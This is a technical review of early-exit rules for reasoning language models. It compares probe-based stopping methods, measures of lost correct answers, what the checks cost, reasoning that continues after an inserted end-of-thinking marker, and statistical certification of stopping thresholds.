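Three other studies trained probes of this more general type. The probe in *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether the final answer has already appeared in the trace. The probe in *LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether stopping now would give a correct answer. The probe in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* distinguishes between no guess, a temporary guess and the final one.

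| Probe | What it predicts | Where it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether the latest answer is correct | End of each chunk with an answer |
| Boppana and colleagues | Which option the model will choose | Any token |
| TERMINATOR | Whether the final answer has appeared | Every token |
| LYNX | Whether stopping now gives a correct answer | "Hmm", "wait" and "alternatively" |
| *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* | No guess, temporary guess or final guess | End of each sentence |

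When the model makes mistakes, a correctness probe can raise accuracy, while a final-answer probe can save tokens on questions the model would get wrong anyway. Suppose a trace gives the answers 12, 15 and 18 and ends with 18. If 15 is correct, a perfect correctness probe stops there and the model gets the question right, while a perfect final-answer probe stops only at 18 and returns the same wrong answer as full reasoning. If the correct answer is 20, the correctness probe never stops the trace, but the final-answer probe stops it at 18 and saves the remaining tokens without lowering accuracy.

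#### TERMINATOR

Nagle and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter model to find where each training trace first reaches its final answer. Text matching would not work, because a number such as 42 may appear many times before the model derives it as the answer. Their probe is a copy of the reasoning model's last layer with a small classifier on top. It makes a prediction at every token, and the trace ends when most of the last ten predictions are above 0.7.

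The results for Qwen3-14B vary greatly by task. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, TERMINATOR | Average share of trace saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.0% | 90.7% | 53% |
| AIME 2025 | 79.9% | 74.2% | 29% |
| HumanEval | 96.9% | 97.1% | 29% |
| GPQA | 60.2% | 59.6% | 13% |

The last column averages the percentage of tokens saved on each question. An operator pays for the total number of tokens, which fell by only 24% on AIME because the probe cut shorter traces by a larger share.

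On MATH-500 and HumanEval, the probe's score usually jumps when the answer appears. On AIME and GPQA, it often rises gradually, with no clear point to stop. Nagle and colleagues compared where the probe stopped with where the answer first appeared in Qwen3-8B's traces. On MATH-500, the typical exit came six or seven tokens after the answer in 93% of traces, about as soon as the vote among ten predictions allows. On AIME, the answer first appeared in the last fifth of the trace 34% of the time, and in those cases the typical exit came too early, which probably explains much of the accuracy loss. On GPQA, the probe tended to stop late, which protected accuracy but saved few tokens.

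The labelling procedure failed on about a quarter of traces, which had a median length of 5,691 tokens, against 3,037 for the traces it labelled. The probe therefore had fewer examples of long, complicated reasoning to train on, which may have made it less accurate on hard questions.

Comparisons with other rules in the same study need caution. DEER scored 27.6% on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-14B, a loss of 52 points, whereas Hosseini and colleagues found a loss of less than five points for the same model on AIME problems. Most of that difference probably comes from the settings or the version of DEER. Nagle and colleagues also tested a version of TERMINATOR that made predictions only at paragraph breaks. With Qwen3-8B, it cut the average trace by 76%, compared with 32% for the version that checks every token, but average accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 77.9%. Because the savings were so different,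 this doesn't show that checking every token is better for an equal saving.

The probe slowed token generation by only 7.5% for Qwen3-14B, but the traces were so much shorter that the average response time on MATH-500 fell from 43 to 19 seconds. Nagle and colleagues processed one request at a time, and their implementation does not yet support the batching that a busy service would use.

#### LYNX

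In one of Akgül and colleagues' examples, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre, and the question asks for the total. When the model writes "Hmm" after restating the question, the probe gives a score of 0.84, which is too low to stop. The model then calculates 2 + 1 = 3 and writes "Wait". The score is now almost 1, so LYNX ends the answer at 258 tokens. Full reasoning uses 1,105 tokens, mostly to recheck the same sum.

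LYNX needs trial answers only during training, when they provide the labels. The probe combines activations from three layers, and its threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a calibration set to limit premature exits. These are the results for QwQ-32B at a confidence setting of 0.95:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, LYNX | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
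| GSM8K | 95.2% | 93.7% | 26% |
| CommonsenseQA | 84.6% | 84.9% | 25% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 22% |
| AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 82.5% | 26% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 63.3% | 19% |

The losses are only three problems on AMC and two on AIME, but LYNX lost accuracy on AIME at all five settings that Akgül and colleagues tried. The abstract's statement that LYNX matched full reasoning on AIME with half the tokens applies to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which solved 7 of the 30 problems with or without LYNX.

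The abstract also reports a gain of up to 12 points on MATH-500, but this is a relative increase of 12%. The score rose 8.2 percentage points, from 68.0% to 76.2%, again with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. For these results, Akgül and colleagues had the model always choose the most likely next token and limited reasoning to 13,000 tokens. As in DEER's early tests, these conditions lower the score for full reasoning. In one trace, the model reasoned in circles until it hit a limit, while LYNX stopped at the 24th checkpoint with the correct answer.

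#### The commitment boundary

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* looks for the sentence where the model settles on its final answer. The researchers had the model give a trial answer after each sentence and recorded its confidence. If the confidence values were 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.88 and 0.90, the boundary would be the fourth sentence, where confidence rises most. Such jumps were common. In traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

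Generating so many trial answers takes too much compute for normal use, so the researchers trained an attention probe to recognise the boundary from recent activations. The trace ends once the probe classifies k sentences in a row as containing the final guess. With the full trace, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on MATH-500 was about 80%. Setting k to 1 saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of that accuracy, a loss of roughly 9 points. Setting k to 5 saved 26% of tokens and kept 98%, a loss of roughly 2 points.

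The researchers also tested the probe, with k set to 2, on three benchmarks outside its training data. It saved 25% of tokens on AIME 2025 and 35% on GPQA-Diamond. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it saved 6%, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. The abstract gives savings of up to 55%, which matches measurements of where the probe would have stopped other models. The conclusion gives 35%.

These results exclude the easiest questions because the researchers kept only traces in which the direct answer was wrong and reasoning made the model much more confident. Questions with a correct direct answer would have offered the largest savings at the lowest risk, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for TERMINATOR or LYNX.

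### Calibration, transfer and access

A threshold has a clear meaning only if the probe is well calibrated, meaning answers scored 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group predictions by score, find the gap between each group's average score and the share of its answers that are correct, and average the gaps. If answers with an average score of 0.90 are correct 84% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.06.

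Zhang and colleagues found an error of at most 0.10 in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset when the training and test questions were of the same type. The probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an error of 0.03 on MATH, but 0.28 when they used it on AIME. A likely reason is overconfidence, since only about 35% of the model's intermediate answers on AIME were correct, compared with 77% on MATH.

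The probe still ranked AIME answers fairly well, scoring a correct answer above a wrong one 76% of the time, compared with 80% for a probe trained on older AIME problems. The threshold transferred much worse than the probe in this case, so an operator could perhaps keep the probe and choose a new threshold using questions from the new task.

In the other studies, probes transferred to new tasks with mixed results. Boppana and colleagues' MMLU probe stayed well calibrated on GPQA-Diamond for R1 but was overconfident for GPT-OSS. LYNX, trained only on mathematics, lost 0.2 points on CommonsenseQA while saving 61% of QwQ-32B's tokens at its loosest setting. Nagle and colleagues' TERMINATOR, when trained only on programming, stopped so late on GPQA that it saved about 4%. A probe that transfers badly can therefore save little, as TERMINATOR did, or lose correct answers, as happened on ZebraLogic.

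A probe works only for the model it was trained on, because models represent information in different ways. Nagle and colleagues spent about 1,416 GPU-hours generating and labelling traces for one model, and an operator who switches models would need to collect new data. They estimate that a probe that saved 30% would make up for this compute after about 200,000 prompts with traces of 16,000 tokens. A large service might reach that number much sooner than a small one.

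Probes also require access to the model's activations, which in practice means access to its weights. Customers of a closed model can't get these, whereas EAT needs only the text of a visible trace. Dong and colleagues keep records of trial answers that others can use to test new stopping rules on an ordinary processor. But the records don't include the activations used by their own probe-based rule, HiddenStop, so anyone studying it has to extract those activations from the traces again.

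### Whether the remaining reasoning is idle

When a probe can decode the final answer a tenth of the way through a trace, the model may already be able to give that answer, or the probe might only be predicting where the reasoning will lead. Interrupting the model and forcing it to answer helps to separate the two possibilities. With R1 on MMLU, forced answers early in the trace were about as accurate as the probe, so the model could already give the answer if stopped. With the 14B and 32B models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace while the probe did not, so a model that is interrupted does not always give the answer that a probe can decode.

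*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* tests the later reasoning more directly by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 and measuring how often the model still gives its original answer.

| Numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% kept the answer | 95% kept the answer |
| 50% | 27% kept the answer | 72% kept the answer |

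The text before the boundary clearly matters more. The researchers call the rest epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. However, the comparison is biased toward this conclusion, because when the later text was changed, the model could still take its answer from the intact earlier reasoning. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, so the model still used the later text, at least when it contradicted what came before.

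Later reasoning can also correct errors. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction into a trace, most trial answers taken immediately afterward were wrong, but the model usually recovered if it continued. In an undisturbed trace, the same checking might change nothing on most questions but still matter on the few where the model had made a mistake.

The studies disagree about what determines how much reasoning comes after the answer has settled. Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty matters most, while *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found larger differences between models. Gemma-4-26B typically reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The choice of questions may explain some of the disagreement, because *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* left out questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning. Such questions are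 probably common in MMLU and produce much of the performative reasoning there.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found words such as "wait" about equally often before and after the boundary, so they can't be used to tell when the reasoning has become redundant. Boppana and colleagues did find a difference between whole traces. Reconsideration, backtracking or sudden realisation appeared in 2.0% of R1's steps when the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, compared with 4.5% in other traces. Frequent changes of direction therefore suggest real uncertainty about the question, but someone who reads the trace to supervise the model can't rely on a single "wait", because it may come long after the answer has settled.

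## How the accuracy cost is defined, measured and bounded

Most studies of early exit report the loss of accuracy as a change in the average, which can hide correct answers lost by stopping early. In one test, Dong and colleagues applied a static budget to Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, and average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 63.7%. The model answered 1.0% of the questions correctly with full reasoning but incorrectly with the budget. Average accuracy still rose because the reverse happened on about 1.7% of the questions.

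### Lost answers and gained answers

Dong and colleagues call the share of lost questions the lost-correct risk, R. It counts every question that full reasoning answers correctly and the early-exit rule does not, as a share of all questions. To see how R relates to accuracy, let F be 1 if full reasoning is correct and 0 if not, and let C be the same for the answer the rule returns:

- Accuracy of full reasoning = Pr(F = 1, C = 1) + Pr(F = 1, C = 0)
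- Accuracy of the rule = Pr(F = 1, C = 1) + Pr(F = 0, C = 1)

The questions that both get right cancel when we subtract one from the other:

accuracy of full reasoning − accuracy of the rule = R − Pr(F = 0, C = 1)

The last term is the share of questions gained by stopping early. Here are 100 invented questions:

| | Early answer correct | Early answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning correct | 74 | 6 | 80 |
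| Full reasoning wrong | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Accuracy falls by 2 points, from 80% to 78%, although R is 6%, because gains offset some of the losses. A rule that lost 12 correct answers and gained 10 would produce the same 2-point drop. Gains can only reduce the drop, so accuracy never falls by more than R, and a limit on R also limits the drop.

An operator who cares only about the average score might accept many losses if there are as many gains, but gains are less dependable. They can come only from questions that full reasoning gets wrong, so an early-exit rule has fewer chances to gain on an easy workload. On multiple-choice questions, some gains are lucky guesses.

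The gap between the two measures can be large. AdaptThink-7B is a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained to skip the trace on easy inputs. It scored 56.7% on MMLU-Pro, a point below the original model's 57.7%, but on 9.5% of all questions the original was right and AdaptThink-7B was wrong. Some of those losses are due to chance, because the two models generated their answers separately, and even two runs of one model disagree on some questions. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests of stopping rules by comparing each shortened trace with the completed version of the same trace.

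R also depends on which answer counts as the result of full reasoning. Dong and colleagues normally add the answer prompt to the end of the complete trace and use the short answer that follows. On GSM8K, R1-Distill-Llama-8B closes its trace after 153 tokens on average and works out the solution in its visible reply. The short answer was right for 66.0% of the questions and the model's own reply for 79.0%. When the short answer is the baseline, questions that only the longer reply gets right can't count as losses, so early exit looks safer than it is for a model like this.

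The definition of accuracy cost also matters when training a stopping rule. LearnStop, developed by Dong and colleagues, takes trial answers at up to 14 checkpoints. At each one, a small classifier uses eight features, including the model's confidence, how often the answer has repeated and the length of the trace, to predict whether stopping would lose a correct answer. When the classifier was trained to predict whether the trial answer was correct instead, token savings were 3.6 to 9.7 percentage points lower with Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500. A correctness classifier discourages stopping on questions the model will get wrong anyway, where stopping loses nothing. Training on correctness saved more tokens in three of the 15 combinations of model and task.

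### What the checks cost

Gross saving counts only the reasoning that a rule cuts. Net saving also subtracts the cost of finding out where to cut, which depends on how the model is served. Without an engine that can branch from processed reasoning, the operator pays to re-send the question and the unfinished trace for each trial answer, and once more each time the model resumes. For a rule that stops at checkpoint j, Dong and colleagues calculate the cost as:

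c = Bⱼ + Σₖ≤ⱼ ℓₖ + p × [Σₖ≤ⱼ (P + Bₖ) + Σₖ<ⱼ (P + Bₖ)]

Bₖ is the length of the trace at checkpoint k, ℓₖ is the length of the trial answer there, and P is the length of the prompt. p is the price of one re-sent token relative to one output token. In the square brackets, the first sum covers the trial answers and the second covers the times the model resumes.

In the earlier ages problem, a rule that checked at 0, 128, 256, 384, 512 and 768 tokens and stopped at the last check would generate 796 tokens, compared with 1,065 for full reasoning. If the prompt has 50 tokens, the operator re-sends 3,878 tokens under this rule, but only 562 with a static budget of 512. The prices below assume that input costs a quarter as much as output and that a cache cuts the price of repeated input by 90%.

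| How the model is served | p | Saving, six checks | Saving, static budget of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching from processed reasoning | 0 | 25% | 51% |
| API with a discounted cache | 0.025 | 16% | 50% |
| API without a cache | 0.25 | −66% | 38% |

Without a cache, the rule with six checks costs two thirds more than letting the model finish. A rule that makes n evenly spaced checks and stops at the last one re-sends about n times the length of the trace, not counting the prompt. At a price of 0.25, four such checks cost as much as generating the trace up to that point.

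Dong and colleagues calculated the price at which LearnStop, with 14 checkpoints, stops saving more than a static budget held to the same limit on lost answers. For Qwen3 models on mathematics, this break-even price was between 0.026 and 0.079:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.043 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.079 | 0.026 |

A cached API at 0.025 is just cheap enough, but an uncached one at 0.25 is far too expensive. On GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, LearnStop saved 50.6% when re-sent text was free, 44.5% with the discounted cache and nothing without a cache. The static budget saved 33.6%, 32.6% and 23.6% under the same three conditions. Checking less often raises the break-even price but gives the rule fewer chances to stop. Here, four checkpoints raised the break-even price to 0.34. With only two checkpoints and free re-sent text, LearnStop's saving fell to 23.7%. On some other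 tasks, the static budget did better even when re-sent text was free.

These are billed prices, and they greatly overstate the delay on an operator's own server. Dong and colleagues switched off the cache in vLLM, so the engine had to process the trace again for every check. With Qwen3-8B and 14 checkpoints, the time per generated token was still only 1.04 times that of full reasoning on MATH-500 and 1.02 times on MMLU-Pro, because processing existing text is much faster than generating it. The test was small, with 50 questions per task and 16 requests at a time, but it suggests that reprocessing the trace doesn't by itself explain why other groups found DEER slower than full reasoning.

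Trial answers need a firm stopping point. On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, LearnStop saved 45.7% and the static budget 34.1% when each trial answer ended at its first line break. When trial answers could run up to 48 tokens, LearnStop saved only 26.7%, because Qwen3-8B often went on to explain its answer. The static budget, which needs just one trial answer, still saved 33.3%.

### Reasoning that continues after the marker

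Some models keep reasoning in their reply after a rule such as DEER or Dynasor has inserted the end-of-thinking marker. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, call this spurious termination. They detect it by looking for a second end-of-thinking marker, which the model writes when it finishes reasoning.

The tests covered four models on GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond. The table gives averages for DEER, with the savings calculated from the reported token counts.

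| Model | Replies with a second marker | Trace tokens saved | Trace and reply tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2% | 26% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 32% | 26% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3% | 22% | 4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 44% | 9% |

For QwQ-32B, DEER shortened the average trace from 4,868 tokens to 2,707, but the reply grew from 636 tokens to 2,282, which offset most of the apparent saving. With Dynasor, 28.4% of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's replies and 22.8% of QwQ-32B's contained a second end-of-thinking marker.

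Counting second markers probably misses some of the extra reasoning. With Dynasor, only 2.8% of Qwen3-14B's replies had a second marker, but the average reply grew from 822 to 1,786 tokens. Some of the added text could be ordinary explanation that the model would otherwise have put in the trace.

Koh and colleagues found no second markers when the model had ended the trace by itself. With DEER and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH-500, second markers became more common as the rule cut more reasoning, reaching about 40% when it cut at least nine tenths of the trace. Replies were also longer when the rule cut more, and words such as "Wait" appeared almost entirely before the second marker. The model seems to do at least part of the reasoning in its reply that the rule was meant to skip.

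One cause is that the model gives the inserted marker too little attention, the weight that each new token places on earlier ones. Koh and colleagues tested this by adding a constant to the marker's attention score while the model wrote its reply. A constant of 4 multiplies the marker's weight by about 55 before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with DEER, this cut the rate of second markers from 16.3% to 3.8%. Boosting the token just before the marker instead made the problem worse, so the improvement depends on which token is boosted.

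QwQ-32B responded much less, falling from 33.9% to 28.0%. It also wrote a second marker in 60.3% of its replies when it had no trace, which looks more like a pattern learned in training than a failure to detect the first marker.

Simpler remedies also worked for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B:

| Change to DEER | Accuracy | Second markers | Reply tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 16.3% | 1,252 |
| More attention to the marker | 75.1% | 3.8% | 667 |
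| Two markers in a row | 73.3% | 4.4% | 761 |
| A transition phrase before the marker | 74.6% | 0.1% | 444 |
| An open answer box after the marker | 74.2% | 1.6% | 136 |
| A ban on writing a second marker | 69.4% | 0.0% | 2,189 |

The transition phrase is the most practical of these because it needs neither access to the model's attention nor a fixed answer format. It raises the combined saving in trace and reply tokens from 4% to 21%. Banning the second marker removes the symptom, but the model then reasons for even longer.

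Stopping the extra reasoning can lower accuracy when DEER exits too early. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had kept reasoning after the marker on 99 MATH-500 problems, and it got 91 of them right. With more attention to the marker, it got 79 right. The hidden reasoning had been correcting some of DEER's premature stops, so a study that counts only trace tokens can attribute to an exit rule both the shorter trace and the accuracy that came from the longer reply. However, accuracy rose on the other 401 problems, and the total for MATH-500 hardly changed.

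### Certifying a threshold

Once an operator has decided how many lost answers are acceptable, the threshold has to keep R below that limit. Measuring R on a calibration set isn't enough, because a threshold that loses one question in 99 might have a true risk of 1%, or a true risk of 6% that the sample happened to understate. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best makes such an underestimate more likely.

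Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a series of statistical tests. The operator picks a risk target α and an error level δ, and the method finds thresholds for which

Pr(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

With α and δ both at 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance of drawing a calibration set that leads the operator to a threshold with a true risk above 5%. Dong and colleagues apply the method to early exit as follows:

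1. Put the thresholds in order from cautious to aggressive, before looking at the calibration results.
2. For the first threshold, count the lost questions, k, among the n calibration questions.
3. Calculate Pr[Bin(n, α) ≤ k], the chance of losing k questions or fewer if the true risk were exactly α.
4. If this chance is at most δ, certify the threshold and test the next one. At the first failure, stop testing.
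5. Use the cheapest certified threshold, or full reasoning if none is cheaper.

Here are invented results for 99 calibration questions and a risk target of 0.05:

| Threshold | Lost questions, k | Pr[Bin(99, 0.05) ≤ k] | Result at δ = 0.05 | Result at δ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.006 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.97 | 1 | 0.039 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.122 | Fail | Not tested |
| 0.93 | 1 | 0.039 | Not tested | Not tested |

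At δ = 0.05, the operator can use the threshold of 0.97. The threshold of 0.93 also lost only one question, but it is unavailable because testing ended before reaching it. This stopping rule makes it safe to test many thresholds on the same questions, because the procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if it passes the earliest unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the operator can then choose freely among the certified thresholds, even by comparing how they perform on the same calibration data.

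The stricter column applies in practice when an operator wants to choose between LearnStop and a static budget, because Dong and colleagues then split δ equally between the two rules, giving each 0.025. On GPQA-Diamond they had 99 calibration questions, so neither rule could lose any of them. With Qwen3-32B, LearnStop alone saved 19.2% of tokens, but choosing between the two rules saved only 7.6%.

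With a larger calibration set, the allowed loss rate is closer to the 5% target. A set of 99 questions allows one loss, or 1.0%, while a set of 660 would allow 23, or 3.5%. Even a threshold with no losses needs at least 59 questions to pass at δ = 0.05, and 72 at δ = 0.025.

The choice of statistical test matters just as much. Hoeffding's inequality, a common alternative, adds a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the measured risk. With 99 questions and δ = 0.05, the margin is 12 percentage points, so no threshold can meet a 5% target. Meeting it would take 600 questions without a loss, ten times as many as the binomial test needs. When Dong and colleagues switched to Hoeffding's inequality, LearnStop's average saving fell from 22.7% to 0.9%.

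### Thought Calibration and Conformal Thinking

How useful a guarantee is depends on which error it limits, and two earlier methods limit different errors. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, use Learn-then-Test to set the threshold of an activation probe. Their preferred probe predicts whether the model's current answer matches the one it would give with its full reasoning budget. This comparison requires no correct answers, which are hard to collect from real users. It also lets the probe end traces on questions that the model will never get right.

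Every lost answer is a changed answer, so a limit on changed answers would also limit R. But it would be stricter than necessary, because it would also count cases where full reasoning replaces a right answer with a wrong one, or one wrong answer with another. Wu and colleagues limit the share of changed answers only indirectly, through a formula that measures the probe's average error. Stopping at a probe score of 0.9, for example, adds 0.1 to the risk if the answer stays the same and 0.9 if it changes. With a threshold of 0.8, an average error of 5% would allow about 6% of answers to change.

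They trained and calibrated the probes on s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult mathematics and science questions. On 50 held-out questions from the same set, the method cut reasoning by up to 60% with little effect on accuracy. On AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500, which were not used for training or calibration, the largest reduction was 20%. The matching-answer probe mostly stayed within its error limits on these three benchmarks, but a probe trained to predict correctness, using the true answers, was overconfident.

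*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) sets two thresholds. The upper one ends the trace when the stopping signal, such as confidence in a trial answer, is high enough. For this threshold, an error is any exit with a wrong answer, even if full reasoning would also get the question wrong. If the rule in the example of 100 invented questions had stopped every trace early, it would have made 22 such errors but lost only 6 answers, so it would meet a 10% limit on R but fail a 10% limit on wrong exits.

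The lower threshold gives up on questions that the model is unlikely to solve. It rises as the trace grows, so the model's confidence has to keep up with a schedule:

λ₋ = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(ω − sB)))

Here ω is the number of tokens so far and B is the token limit. The threshold rises from about l to about u. The parameter c sets how steeply it rises, and s sets the point in the budget where it is halfway between l and u. If l is 0, u is 0.9 and s is 0.5, the model needs a confidence of 0.45 by the middle of its budget.

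The error for giving up at a given point is the share of the trial answers from that point onwards that would have been correct. If ten trial answers remain and only the last is correct, full reasoning would have solved the problem, so giving up adds one full lost answer to R but only a tenth of one to this measure. The measure therefore understates the loss most on hard problems that the model solves late.

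Wang and colleagues tested when giving up helps by running Qwen3-8B on AIME and GPQA-Diamond questions mixed in fixed proportions. When the model could solve three quarters of the questions, the lower threshold added little. When it could solve half or fewer, its confidence on many traces never rose high enough to stop, and giving up saved a substantial number of tokens at similar accuracy. An operator would still have to decide what to do with the abandoned questions, such as sending them to a stronger model. PUMA's fallback and CoDE-Stop also end unpromising traces, but neither bounds the errors this causes.

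Conformal Thinking certifies thresholds with Hoeffding's inequality. The plain binomial test is unsuitable for the lower threshold because it is designed for losses that either happen or don't, and the lower threshold's errors can be fractional. Wang and colleagues choose the upper threshold before the lower one to keep the search manageable, and they acknowledge that this gives up some rigour. The share of wrong answers can still rise above its limit if the lower threshold discards a larger proportion of correct answers than of wrong ones.

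| Method | Error it limits | Certification | Can give up on a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Probe's error in predicting whether the answer will change | Learn-then-Test | No separate threshold |
| Wang and colleagues | Wrong exits, and giving up too soon | Hoeffding's inequality | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues | Correct answers lost by stopping | Learn-then-Test with a binomial test | No |

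### When the questions change

All three guarantees assume that the questions a service receives resemble those in its calibration set. To test what happens when they don't, Dong and colleagues certified a rule on one benchmark and used it, unchanged, on another. They did this for 44 pairs of benchmarks across four models, with a target of 5%. The static budget and LearnStop each exceeded the target in 18 pairs, although LearnStop adapts to each question.

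Most failures occurred when the calibration task had shorter traces than the new one. In those cases, the static budget exceeded the target in 17 of 22 pairs and LearnStop in 16. With Qwen3-8B, both rules lost more than a fifth of all questions when moved from GSM8K to MATH-500. The worst case, with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was a loss of 50.8%. Moving from long traces to short ones was much safer but wasted most of the potential saving. The static budget saved 6.7% on average, whereas one calibrated on the new task would have saved 24.3%.

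Recalibrating on the new task brought the average risk back below 5% in all 44 pairs, even when LearnStop kept its old classifier. With only 25 or 50 new questions, no early-exit rule could pass, so the procedure returned to full reasoning. With 200, the static budget saved 19.1%, compared with 23.8% with the complete calibration sets. An operator also has to notice that the questions have changed. The served answers can't show this, because the model never produced the answers it would have given after more reasoning. Dong and colleagues recommend a regular audit in which the model also finishes its reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers.

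Wang and colleagues report better results when the task changed. Errors stayed within the target when they calibrated on AIME and tested on GPQA-Diamond, and also in the reverse direction. Much of this may be due to the wide safety margin of Hoeffding's inequality, which is 17 points for 50 questions at δ = 0.05 and leaves room for error to rise on the new task. Their lower threshold was less robust, often making the model give up too early when the new traces were longer than those in the calibration set, because its schedule depends on length.

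Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, try to do without a calibration set. Their rule compares the stopping signal with its own recent trend, so it needs no fixed threshold for the signal. It keeps a running measure of evidence, E, which starts at 1 and changes after every paragraph:

E ← E × (1 + λφ)

φ is positive when the signal is above its trend and negative when it is below, and λ, at most 0.5, sets how strongly each step counts. The trace ends when E reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. If λ were 0.5 and φ were 0.3 at every step, that would take 22 steps. A second measure tracks evidence that the signal is falling, and the method abandons the trace when that measure reaches its own limit.

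If φ is zero or negative on average at every step, the chance that E ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the rule checks. This bound covers only false alarms about the signal, not lost answers, because a signal can rise steadily while the answer is wrong. For example, the signal that worked best for Lee and colleagues was the number of identical trial answers in a row, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B repeated a wrong answer (37) ten times before it corrected itself.

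Lee and colleagues tested the rule on three models and four sets of mathematics problems. With at most half the tokens of full reasoning, it averaged 57.4% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for the best version of Conformal Thinking. Without the option to give up, the gap was much smaller, 56.7% to 54.5%. Conformal Thinking had only 50 calibration questions per test, which is very few for Hoeffding's inequality, and it did worse when they applied its thresholds to other models and datasets. Full reasoning scored 72.6%, so halving the tokens with the new rule lowered accuracy by about 15 points. These scores are also the best accuracy within each token budget after trying many values of α. An operator who wants to know how many correct answers a particular α will lose still needs questions with known answers.

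## How savings and losses differ between easy and hard tasks

The same stopping rule can save half the tokens on school arithmetic but less than a fifth on graduate-level science. Separate studies rarely show how much of this difference comes from the task, because they also differ in models, thresholds and ways of counting tokens. Dong and colleagues kept these the same. They tested a static budget, rules based on a single signal, and their learned rule, LearnStop, on the same traces. They certified every rule to lose at most 5% of all questions.

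### Three kinds of rule under one limit

The test covers 15 settings, each pairing a model with a task. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro. Both Qwen3 models also answered GPQA-Diamond, and Qwen3-8B answered AQuA, a set of multiple-choice math word problems.

The single-signal rules take trial answers at up to 14 checkpoints and stop when one number passes a threshold. That number is the model's confidence, its entropy, the count of identical answers in a row, or the latest jump in confidence. In each setting, the certification procedure chooses the cheapest of the four. LearnStop reads the same trial answers but combines eight features:

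| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of the tokens so far; number of the checkpoint |
| Confidence | Mean log-probability and mean entropy of the trial answer's tokens |
| Stability | Whether the answer repeats the previous one; length of the current run; share of trial answers so far that agree with it |
| Backtracking | How often words such as "wait" occur in the trace |

LearnStop uses a weighted sum of the features to estimate the probability that stopping is safe, as a simple activation probe does. It ends the trace at the first checkpoint where this probability passes its threshold. The next table shows results for two of the four models, and its token counts include trial answers.

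| Model and task | Saving, static budget | Saving, single signal | Saving, LearnStop | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, LearnStop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 33.6% | 38.5% | 50.6% | 96.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 18.3% | 10.2% | 28.7% | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | 33.4% | 25.6% | 19.2% | 82.3% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 4.7% | 6.1% | 19.2% | 63.0% | 62.3% |
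| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 16.5% | 3.1% | 8.2% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 22.9% | 9.7% | 18.8% | 88.5% | 86.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MMLU-Pro | 24.2% | 12.8% | 19.8% | 58.9% | 57.3% |

LearnStop beat the static budget most clearly on GSM8K and MATH-500 with the Qwen3 models, where it saved 10 to 17 percentage points more. On MMLU-Pro, the static budget saved 4 to 14 points more with all four models. The smaller gaps are unreliable. The static budget first led by 5 points with Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, but when Dong and colleagues generated new traces, LearnStop led by 3 points in one of two repeats. But on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, LearnStop's lead stayed between 16 and 19 points.

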